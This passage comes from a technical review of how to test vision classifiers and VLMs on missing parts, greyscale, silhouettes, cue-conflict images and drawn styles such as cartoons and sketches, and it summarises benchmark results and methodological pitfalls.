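An ImageNet classifier's label can show only whether the classifier recognized the subject. The list of classes includes "mountain bike" but not "mountain bike without a front wheel", so a classifier that answers "mountain bike" before and after the wheel is removed is scored as correct both times, whether or not it detected the change. Lower confidence doesn't show that it detected the change, since glare or an odd background can also lower confidence. To test whether a model detects that a part is missing, a tester needs a model that can answer a question about the part, such as a VLM, or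 a detector that searches for it.

### Recognition from fragments

Much of the evidence on recognition comes from crops, which are easier to make than pictures of incomplete objects. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They started with the whole object and kept cropping it or lowering its resolution while at least half of the viewers could still name it. The search ended at a "minimal recognisable image", which most people recognised even though they failed on every slightly smaller or coarser version.

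The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise the next reduced version. On the same crops, the gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that those models lacked.

But the crops came from a search based on human answers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, ran a similar search on a neural network and found a gap of 0.99 on the same photographs. The network therefore has its own minimal images, which differ from people's. The 0.99 is the change in a single network's probability, whereas the human figure is an average over viewers who don't all fail at the same point, so the 0.99 doesn't mean that the network is more sensitive than people are.

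Tiny changes to a crop can also alter a network's answer. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square crop of several sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs. Making a crop two pixels narrower could change whether a ResNet classified it correctly. This happened for nearly 8% of crops whose sides were a fifth of the image's shorter side, and almost 2% at four fifths. People could hardly tell the two versions apart. A result from one crop of one photograph is therefore weak evidence, and a tester should shift each crop slightly and average the answers.

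Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can use nothing except fragments. A BagNet looks at each small patch $x_i$ separately, computes its evidence $e_c$ for every class $c$ and averages over all $n$ patches:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_c(x_i)$$

The position of a patch does not affect the model's answer. With patches 33 pixels wide, which cover about 2% of the image, the correct class was among the top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Patches 17 pixels wide were enough to match AlexNet. A model can therefore do well on ImageNet without any information about how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

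Standard networks share this weakness to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of photographs but kept their local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognize. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations when pictures contain little texture, but that the features they need still span at most 4 to 5% of the image.

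### When one part decides the label

BagNets show which image patches produce a label. Brendel and Bethge found that the networks detected flamingos mainly by their beaks. They also found that human fingers were strong evidence for the tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up and show off. A classifier that relies on those fingers may fail when an editor removes the hand, even though the fish is complete.

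Suppose a BagNet finds the following evidence in a picture of a flamingo.

| Part | Evidence for "flamingo" | Evidence for "white stork" |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 2 |
| Body | 2 | 3 |
| Legs | 1 | 3 |
| Whole bird | 9 | 8 |

The network labels the whole bird correctly, by 9 to 8. It also succeeds with the beak alone, by 6 to 2. Without the beak it answers "white stork", by 6 to 3, even though most of the bird is still there. Removing the legs makes the correct answer more secure, at 8 to 5. If $\Delta_i$ is the evidence from part $i$ for the correct class minus that for its closest rival, losing part $j$ changes the answer when

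$$\Delta_j > \sum_i \Delta_i$$

which holds for the beak because 4 is greater than 1. The formula ignores any evidence in whatever fills the gap.

How much a part matters depends on the other classes on the list. The beak would matter far less if the list contained no storks. People probably rely on some parts more than others too. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* uses a hammer as a thought experiment. The handle alone could belong to many tools, but the head alone still suggests a hammer.

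An average would hide such differences, so testers should report accuracy separately for each missing part. They should also show the classifier each part alone, because a part can be enough for recognition without being necessary. Wrong answers are also informative. For example, a classifier that labels a bicycle without its front wheel "unicycle", which is an ImageNet class, has at least responded to the remaining wheel.

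### Missingness bias

A black or grey rectangle over the wheel can by itself change the classifier's answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of squares. They compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, both trained with only basic image augmentation so that neither had an advantage from training on blanked regions.

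When parts of a photograph were blacked out, the ResNet responded to the pattern of black squares instead of the parts still visible. Its prediction for a picture of a flatworm changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. With half of each photograph blacked out, its predictions for the whole set shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class.

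Blanking therefore needs the same kind of control as generative editing, here a rectangle of the same size and shape on the background beside the bicycle. Suppose accuracy is 90% on untouched photographs, 78% with a rectangle on the background and 60% with the rectangle over the wheel. About 12 points of the 30-point drop come from the rectangle and 18 from the loss of the wheel. The split is approximate because a rectangle on the subject may be more disruptive than one beside it.

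### Blanking, dropping tokens and inpainting

Changing the fill colour does little to reduce the bias. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the bias was much the same. Blurring the region caused less bias but also removed less information, and they could still roughly recognise pictures that they had blurred completely.

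Retraining works better. After training on images with half of the squares blacked out, the ResNet kept its original answer far more often. But retraining produces a different classifier, which may depend on the wheel more or less than the one the tester wanted to examine.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner method. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Their later layers accept any number of tokens, so the software can discard those for the removed region. ViT-S's prediction then mostly stayed the same even when large areas were removed, and when it changed, it was often to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Some of the benefit comes from the architecture, since ViT-S also showed much less bias than the ResNet when both received black squares, but dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

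When the tokens covering a bicycle's front wheel are dropped, the model receives no information about that part of the image. In a real photograph of a bicycle without a front wheel, the same area shows the road or a wall, which is evidence that the wheel is absent. Dropping tokens measures how much a classifier needs the wheel, and is in this respect closer to occlusion than to a missing part. Inpainting produces a picture of the object without the part, provided the generator doesn't draw the part again. Jain and colleagues did not test inpainting, so their results don't show whether it causes less bias than the other methods.

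| Method | What replaces the part | Which models it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking | A flat colour or noise | Any | The fill can change the answer, especially in convolutional networks |
| Blanking after retraining | The same fill, now familiar | Models the tester can train | The retrained model is not the original one |
| Dropping tokens | Nothing | Vision transformers whose code the tester can change | The model gets no evidence that the part is absent; patches on the part's edge go too |
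| Inpainting | Plausible background | Any | The part may return, and the edit leaves traces |

The best choice for a classifier is probably inpainting, with a control edit of the same size on the background. Dropping tokens is a useful second test if the model supports it.

### Asking whether the part is there

*MissingBench-Verified* tests whether a model detects that a part is missing. Each of its 452 edited photographs lacks one part that the object needs in order to work, such as a kettle's spout or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser, so the picture conflicts with what a model would predict. The set covers 387 different part names. On 3 and 4 October 2026, Luo and colleagues sent the edited photographs and their originals, one at a time, to nine VLMs and asked whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. One pass over all nine models cost about 18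 dollars.

The last column of the table gives the results when the models also received a report from a simulated detector.

| Model | Originals correct | Removed part "not visible" | Removed part "clearly visible" | "Not visible" after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 23.5% | 61.5% |
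| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 33.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 34.3% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 50.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 39.2% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% | not tested |

The nine models answered between 94% and 100% of the original photographs correctly, so they can identify the named parts at that size and angle. On the edited photographs they were right only 40 to 70% of the time, and five of them were below 50%. All nine were wrong on 73 items and all nine were right on 72. When wrong, every model answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see", so most of the errors were not borderline judgements.

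Naming the part in the question might suggest that it is there, so Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see. Models also leave out parts that are present, so the team subtracted the rate of such omissions on the original photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash left the removed part off its list for 80.2% of the edited photographs and left the same parts off for 13.6% of the originals, which gives a corrected score of 66.6%. The five models ranked in the same order as before, each within 8 points of its earlier score, so the wording of the question explains little of the failure.

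The team gave the models a simulated report that a detector had not found the part. When the report came after the model's first answer, the share of "not visible" answers rose by 6 to 30 points, but 44 to 85% of the original errors remained. When the report came before the question, the average share rose by only 7 points. These gains don't show that the models made better use of the picture. The team used the report only with edited photographs, where it was always true, so a model that followed any report, true or false, would also have improved. The request after the first answer also told the model to reconsider, which may explain part of the gain.

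Real detectors were poor at distinguishing the edited photographs from the originals. Luo and colleagues gave the name of the part to three programs that search an image for whatever a text describes and return a confidence score. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen edited photograph. A perfect detector would reach 1, and guessing gives 0.5. OWLv2 reached 0.64, YOLOE 0.59 and Grounding DINO 0.49. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 still reported the part in 74% of the edited photographs, compared with 86% of the originals. Adding one of these detectors to a VLM would therefore not provide a reliable check.

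The benchmark never asks what the object is, so these scores say nothing about recognition.

### Extra legs and missing chess pieces

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five VLMs from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures that similarly conflict with expectation. The best-known are pictures of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. These animals have an extra part rather than a missing one, but a model that answers from general knowledge will fail in the same way.

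All five models counted correctly on unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, their accuracy averaged 2.1%, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

A model could fail at counting without being misled by expectation, so Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal with four legs. Across all the kinds of altered subject in the study, the models averaged 25% accuracy on these questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Poor counting alone would be unlikely to produce such consistent errors in one direction.

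Some of the other tasks involve removal. The models averaged 26% accuracy on chessboards set up for the start of a game with one piece removed or replaced. The three models that reason before answering scored between 27% and 44%, and the other two scored about 9%. The team also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. Average accuracy on that cell was 17% when a mark was missing and 28% when one was added or replaced. The models could not have memorised these grids, yet more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The rest of a picture can therefore bias a model's answer, and a bicycle's frame and rear wheel may lead a model to answer as if a missing front wheel were there.

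Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy over all tasks from 17% to 38%, and the share of responses that matched the expected answer fell from 76% to 35%. Familiar surroundings therefore seem to contribute to the errors, although accuracy was still low without them.

### Where the error arises

A model may fail to detect a missing part because its internal representation doesn't encode the absence, or because the representation encodes it but the model loses the information before producing its answer.

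In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) describe a process that could contribute to such errors. They studied how VLMs identify visible parts of animals, such as a cat's ear. When they cut the ear's patches off from the rest of the image inside the vision encoder, the language model largely recovered the part's identity from context, which is useful when the visual features are weak. If the same process ran on a patch of road where a wheel should be, the model might identify the patch as a wheel, but the researchers did not test absent parts.

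Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, answered "not visible" for only 29% of the edited photographs. Luo and colleagues checked whether the information missing from its answers was present inside the network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal values. From the second layer onwards, the probe separated edited photographs from originals with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. The model's own answers reached 0.82 when it had to reply without reasoning first.

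The team then added the average difference between edited and original photographs to the model's internal state. With the largest amount added, correct answers on edited photographs rose from 28% to 65%, but the model also reported a present part as missing in 22% of the originals, up from 3%. Its average accuracy across the two sets rose only from 63% to 72%, so much of the apparent gain came from a greater tendency to answer "not visible". A prompt to act as a careful inspector and think step by step had a similar but smaller effect.

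Vo and colleagues found an even larger gap in a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-S. A probe on the output of its vision encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The full model scored 50%, the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

Both results could come from traces of image editing, so they may not show that the models have the information and don't use it. The probe in the study by Luo and colleagues learned to separate edited from unedited photographs, and a generative editor had redrawn most of the edited ones, often at a new resolution. The probe already reached 0.87 at the first layer, which is early for something as abstract as a missing part. When the team trained probes on small areas of the image, an area far from the missing part worked as well as the place where the part had been (0.734 against 0.727). The far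 area shows nothing of the missing part, so the probe was probably detecting signs of the edit, although a network can carry some information from one area to another. The same doubt applies to the animals, because an image editor had added the fifth leg.

Traces of editing are less of a problem for the main *MissingBench-Verified* result, because they are evidence that something was removed and so would be more likely to raise a model's score than to lower it. Leftover pieces of the removed part could lower the score, but the annotators almost never saw any.

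In one experiment, Vo and colleagues avoided both editing and familiar objects by repeating the test with drawings of four or five plain rectangles. The probe was right 99% of the time and the full model 66%. So this model loses information even when no number is usual, and a bias toward the usual number can't be the whole reason for its errors on animals. A similar control for missing parts would compare photographs with the wheel erased to photographs with a piece of background of the same size erased. If a probe could tell these apart on bicycles it had not been trained on, that would be much better evidence that the network encodes the wheel's absence.

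## Testing without colour or surface detail

A greyscale copy of a photograph shows the whole beagle, unobstructed. An ordinary program can make the copy without leaving the editing traces that complicate tests with missing parts. Removing the fine pattern of the coat is harder, because no program can cleanly separate an animal's surface from its shape. This difficulty has caused much of a long dispute about what classifiers rely on.

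### What a greyscale image keeps

The brightness $Y$ of a grey pixel is usually this weighted average of its red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255:

$$Y = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

Green has the largest weight because the human eye is most sensitive to it. For a tan pixel from the beagle's coat, with values 200, 150 and 100, the sum is 59.8 + 88.05 + 11.4 = 159.25, which rounds to 159. Most classifiers expect three values per pixel, so the program writes 159 into all three.

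A light green pixel from the lawn (110, 200, 80) also comes out at 159. Where fur and grass of these colours meet, the dog's outline disappears, so the test removes a little shape along with the colour. This is rarely a serious problem, since coat and lawn seldom have the same brightness all the way round the dog. Whether the two pixels match also depends on the formula. With the weights for high-definition television (0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722), the fur pixel becomes 157 and the grass pixel 172, so a tester should report which weights the program used. The markings, the pattern of the fur and the shading that makes the body look round all remain.

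### Which classes need colour

In early tests, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) worked well without colour. Geirhos and colleagues included greyscale and false-colour images in a 2018 comparison of people with three networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) found that people and four networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones. But the test used only pictures that all four networks had named correctly in colour, which left out the difficult ones. The answers were also limited to 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "car".

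Tests that use broad categories miss much of the effect of colour. A bird is still recognisable in greyscale, but ImageNet classifiers must also distinguish indigo buntings from goldfinches and lemons from oranges, which is harder without colour. As with parts, the importance of colour depends on the other classes on the list. Red foxes and Arctic foxes differ in brightness as well as hue, so greyscale should affect that distinction less.

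The average over all classes is also a poor guide, because it can hide large drops in a few of them. Suppose a classifier relies so heavily on colour for 20 of the 1,000 classes that its accuracy on each falls by 45 points when colour is removed, while its accuracy on the other 980 stays the same. Average accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. A tester should therefore list the drop for each class and check which wrong answers replaced the right ones.

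False colour is a useful second test. It keeps the brightness of each pixel but changes the hue, so a lemon might turn blue. A classifier that does well on grey lemons and badly on blue ones can recognise lemons without colour, but the wrong colour still misleads it.

The subject matter also affects how much a model relies on colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) compared models from three fields by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images emphasised colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the others. A small drop in accuracy on greyscale ImageNet images is therefore little evidence that a classifier for stained tissue would also work well without colour.

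### Training with colour changes

The simplest way to reduce the drop is to turn some of the training images grey. If a program does this to each image with probability $q$, training minimises

$$L = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] + q\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(g(x)),y)]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its error on one image with label $y$, and $g(x)$ is the grey version of image $x$. A classifier that uses only hue to recognise oranges does badly on the second term, so it has to learn other features as well.

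A network trained on both colour and grey pictures can distinguish between them, so it may still learn to use colour whenever it is present. If the training set also contains pictures with randomly changed hues, such as blue oranges, hue becomes unreliable even in colour pictures, and the network learns to give it less weight. Compared with adding grey pictures alone, this should improve accuracy more on falsely coloured images but reduce it more on classes that differ mainly in hue.

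Many newer models have seen grey pictures during training. SimCLR, a 2020 method for learning from unlabelled images, turns a fifth of them grey. Its main training task is to match two crops of the same photograph, which the network could do by comparing colours if they were left unchanged. *DeiT III*, a 2022 training recipe for vision transformers, picks greyscale, blur or inverted brightness at random for each image. Models trained on web images have also seen plenty of old black-and-white photographs. Greyscale is hardly out-of-distribution for these models, so a small drop in accuracy shows that the training worked but not that the model would cope with an unfamiliar change.

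### Removing the surface

A silhouette removes much more than greyscale does. The program fills the dog's outline with black and makes the rest white, which removes the fur, shading, eyes, muzzle and the line between a leg and the belly. An unaltered photograph is the wrong baseline because the silhouette has lost its background too. Removing features in stages shows how much accuracy is lost at each stage. Suppose a classifier scores 88% on coloured objects on white, 85% on the same objects in grey, 72% after smoothing has blurred the fur, and 41% on silhouettes. Colour accounts for 3 points of the drop and fine texture for roughly 13. The last 31 points come from the loss of everything else inside the outline, or from the large black area itself.

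Black areas can themselves mislead a classifier. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares in images, a ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle". Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions the same wrong answer for manipulated images. Repeating the test with the object's average grey instead of black shows how much the black contributes.

An edge drawing keeps more of the shape. The program measures how quickly brightness changes at each point,

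$$|\nabla Y| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial y}\right)^2}$$

and draws a line wherever the result exceeds a threshold. A low threshold turns every tuft of fur into a line, which brings the texture back, and a high one breaks up the outline.

In the 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings. Edge drawings usually contain more shape information than silhouettes, so a lack of shape information can't explain the wider gap. The team noted that the networks had not been trained on such pictures, and thin black lines on white look very unlike a photograph. This unfamiliarity probably explains some of the gap on silhouettes too.

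The same group tested newer models in 2021 on 17 sets of altered images, including greyscale, silhouettes and edge drawings. The best models, most of them trained on very large image collections, did better than people on most of the sets. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which lowered their scores.

### Silhouettes in 2026

The largest silhouette comparison so far appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. One version was a plain black silhouette. Another showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third filled the picture with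 rows of small objects, which kept their inner details but removed the usual large outline.

All the networks did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. Kato and colleagues attribute this to people relying first on overall form, while networks rely first on local details and surface patterns.

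The result is unlikely to come from one poor design, because the networks were numerous and varied. It is less informative about particular categories, because each had only about five pictures. A network can also do worse than people on silhouettes for several reasons, including that the pictures look unfamiliar.

Fragmented outlines are a harder version of the same task. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, in broken-up black-and-white images. The group's 2025 paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reports that people did well with only a few pieces of contour, while most networks scored barely above the roughly 8% expected from guessing. Only models trained on around five billion images began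 to approach human performance. The amount of training data therefore seems to matter a great deal, although a collection of that size also contains many line drawings and logos.

### The cue-conflict test

Silhouettes show what a classifier can do with shape alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture by making pictures in which the two belong to different classes, like the cat with elephant skin. Other examples in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* are a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. The team made most such pictures with style transfer, in which a program keeps the layout of one picture and adjusts its pixels until the local patterns match those of another.

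If the answer for the cat with elephant skin is "cat", it counts as a shape decision, and if it is "elephant", as a texture decision. The test leaves out all other answers:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape bias in the 2019 study |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

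Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. To try to change this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, creating a new training set called Stylized-ImageNet. In these images, texture no longer predicts the class, but large shapes mostly do. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five answers for only 16.4% of the repainted ones. After training on the repainted images, it reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It still scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the original network.

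So training can change ResNet-50's preference for texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith got networks to choose shape most of the time without any paintings, by cropping the training images less aggressively and adding colour changes, noise and blur (*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). These changes had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture. Scale can also help. Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, reached a shape bias of 87% in 2023. For VLMs, the prompt matters too. Gavrikov and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the wording moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%.

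### What the shape bias leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model is right. A classifier that names the shape in 60 of 100 pictures and the texture in 20 has a shape bias of 75%, the same as one that names the shape in 15, the texture in 5 and something unrelated in the other 80. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) criticises the measure for this reason and because a model may be good at using both cues.

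*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 pictures of 3D models from many viewpoints, each with the texture of something else. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. The texture bias is therefore 27 / (35 + 27), or about 44%. This calculation excludes the more than a third of trials in which the networks named neither.

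*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* asked people to name either the shape or the texture. They got 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures right. The tasks differed because the networks received no such instruction, but 87% is well above the networks' total for both cues together. The networks' main problem on these pictures was therefore poor recognition of shape, whatever their preference. People can often name a texture when asked, so their shape bias of 96% in 2019 reflects a choice and is weak evidence of what they are able to see.

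### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken shape, texture or colour in ordinary pictures, leave the other two as intact as possible, and measure how much accuracy falls in both people and networks. This avoids the forced choice between cues. They find that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture. This reliance on local shape is much weaker with modern training methods and in newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers.

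A single classifier that adds up the evidence from shape and texture for each class could produce both this result and the 2019 result, even though they appear to contradict each other.

| Picture | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for the closest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 from shape + 2 from texture | 2.5 | Cat |
| Texture suppressed | 3 from shape | 2.5 | Cat |
| Shape suppressed | 2 from texture | 2.5 | Wrong |
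| Cat shape, elephant texture | 3 from shape | 4 from texture | Elephant |

This classifier looks dependent on shape in the suppression test and biased towards texture in the cue-conflict test. The last row gives texture a weight of 4 because style transfer usually spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background, so there is far more of it than in an ordinary photograph. The cue-conflict test measures which cue has more influence on the classifier's answer at the strengths the tester has chosen. Suppression measures which cue the classifier needs, so it can miss a cue that the classifier uses heavily but can replace with another.

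It is also difficult to suppress one cue without affecting the others. For example, cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them destroys the outline but adds false edges along the cuts. Smoothing removes fur, but also whiskers and the sharp rim of an ear. A tester can vary the size of the squares or the strength of the smoothing, and should trust a ranking of the cues only if it holds across reasonable settings.

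Part of the dispute is about terminology. The BagNets built by Brendel and Bethge recognised flamingos from small patches containing the beak, without needing the outline of the whole bird. Someone who treats every feature except overall shape as texture would count the beak as texture, but Burgert and colleagues class a small part with a definite form as local shape.

### Whether the silhouette results settle the dispute

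The 2026 silhouette results fit both accounts. A classifier that relies on texture should fail on silhouettes because they have none. One that relies on local shape should also do badly, because a silhouette lacks the eyes, the muzzle and every other part inside the outline. The other pictures in Kato and colleagues' study distinguish better between the two accounts.

| Picture | Classifier that relies on texture | Classifier that relies on local shape | Classifier that relies on the overall outline |
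|---|---|---|---|
| Black silhouette | Fails | Mostly fails | Succeeds |
| Fur without an outline | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Many small objects in rows | Succeeds | Succeeds | Uncertain, since each small object still has its own outline |

High accuracy on isolated fur would support the texture account, while low accuracy on fur but high accuracy on the rows of objects would support Burgert and colleagues. The networks do worse than people on silhouettes, but this is evidence only that they use the overall outline less well than people do.

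Other evidence against that idea is strong, at least for older convolutional networks. When the parts of a silhouette are rearranged, human accuracy falls to 28%, but the networks still give the same labels. Small changes along the contour make the networks fail but cause people no difficulty. These networks do use shape in silhouettes, but only over short stretches of the edge.

Kayyam (2026) argues more strongly in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information through their layers once and in one direction, are biased towards texture because of their architecture. He concludes that more data or augmentation won't fix this, and that vision needs new designs that combine information from across the image. The results with Stylized-ImageNet and milder cropping are evidence against the claim that training can't fix the bias, since ordinary convolutional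 networks came to prefer shape after changes in training alone. But a network with a high shape bias may have learned to recognise pieces of contour instead of patches of skin, without using the arrangement of the whole object, so Kayyam could still be right about overall shape.

Visual anagrams test overall shape more directly. Each pair of pictures contains the same pieces in two arrangements, which show objects from two different classes. The model scores only if it names both. A model that just adds up evidence from separate pieces, as a BagNet does, would get the same total for both pictures and give the same answer, so it could never score. The two pictures also share the same texture, so a model can't use texture to tell them apart.

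*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports widely varying scores for 86 models. The best were vision transformers trained without labels or on captions, including DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. Models with higher scores also tended to resist noise better and rely more on the object than on its background. The best models differ from a classic ResNet in architecture, training data and training method, so their scores do not show whether a convolutional network could do as well with the same training.

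## Testing with cartoons and other drawn styles

A cartoon beagle lacks the fur texture of a photographed one, and flat areas of colour replace the shading that makes the body look round. Dark lines run along edges where a photograph has only a change of brightness. The head is often too large for the legs, and the background, such as a lawn, may be missing. *CartoonGAN*, which describes a method for turning photographs into cartoons, lists simplification, clear edges, smooth shading and simple textures as marks of the style. Test sets differ in which of these changes they include.

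No one has a measure of how far a drawing departs from a photograph, but *COCO-O* (2023), a test for object detectors, roughly orders image types by this distance: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Each type keeps less colour, texture and shape detail than the one before.

### Drawings collected from the web

The instructions for ImageNet's labellers excluded paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) collected such pictures into a test set called ImageNet-R (for "renditions"). It has 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, paintings, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr with phrases like "lighthouse cartoon", paid workers to pick out the correct results, and had graduate students check them again. They avoided classes that are too alike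 to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

ImageNet-Sketch is narrower in style but covers all 1,000 classes. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch*, it has 50 images per class, which its makers found by searching Google for "sketch of" and the class name, limiting the results to black and white, and cleaning them by hand. The cleaning missed mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class, which Hendrycks and colleagues had to leave out when they reused the sketches in ImageNet-R.

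The first ImageNet-R scores, from 2020, are now history, but they show how large the problem was.

| Model | Photographs of the same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on about ten times as many labelled images | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 with two kinds of image augmentation | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-101, a larger network | 93.8% | 42.5% |
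| ResNeXt-101 with the same augmentation | 93.9% | 52.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.9% | 75.8% |

A year later, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reported an error of only 17.4% for EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network.

Drawings also make the classes harder to separate inside a network. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded which connections carried strong signals for each class and measured how much these patterns differed between classes. For ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 on photographs and 0.078 on ImageNet-R. The smaller difference is consistent with the low accuracy but doesn't explain it.

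Collected drawings are useful because people made them, with the distortions that artists like. Their main weakness is that no drawing has a matching photograph, so the pose, viewpoint and background change along with the style. The mix of styles is also uneven. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) count 15 styles in ImageNet-R, with between 508 and 5,673 images each, and some combinations of class and style have only one image. A class may therefore score low because its images happen to be in a difficult style.

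DomainNet has about 596,000 images in 345 classes and separates paintings, clip art and sketches. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* compared results on an ImageNet-compatible version of DomainNet with results on ImageNet-R and found a correlation above 0.8 for every style except real photographs. Models that do well on one kind of drawing thus tend to do well on others.

Some images in test sets of drawings are photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked 1,000 images each from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch by hand. In ImageNet-R, 2% were ordinary photographs and 12% were ambiguous, such as a sculpture with real objects around it. In ImageNet-Sketch, 5% were photographs. Such images inflate a classifier's score on drawings.

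### Photographs filtered to look drawn

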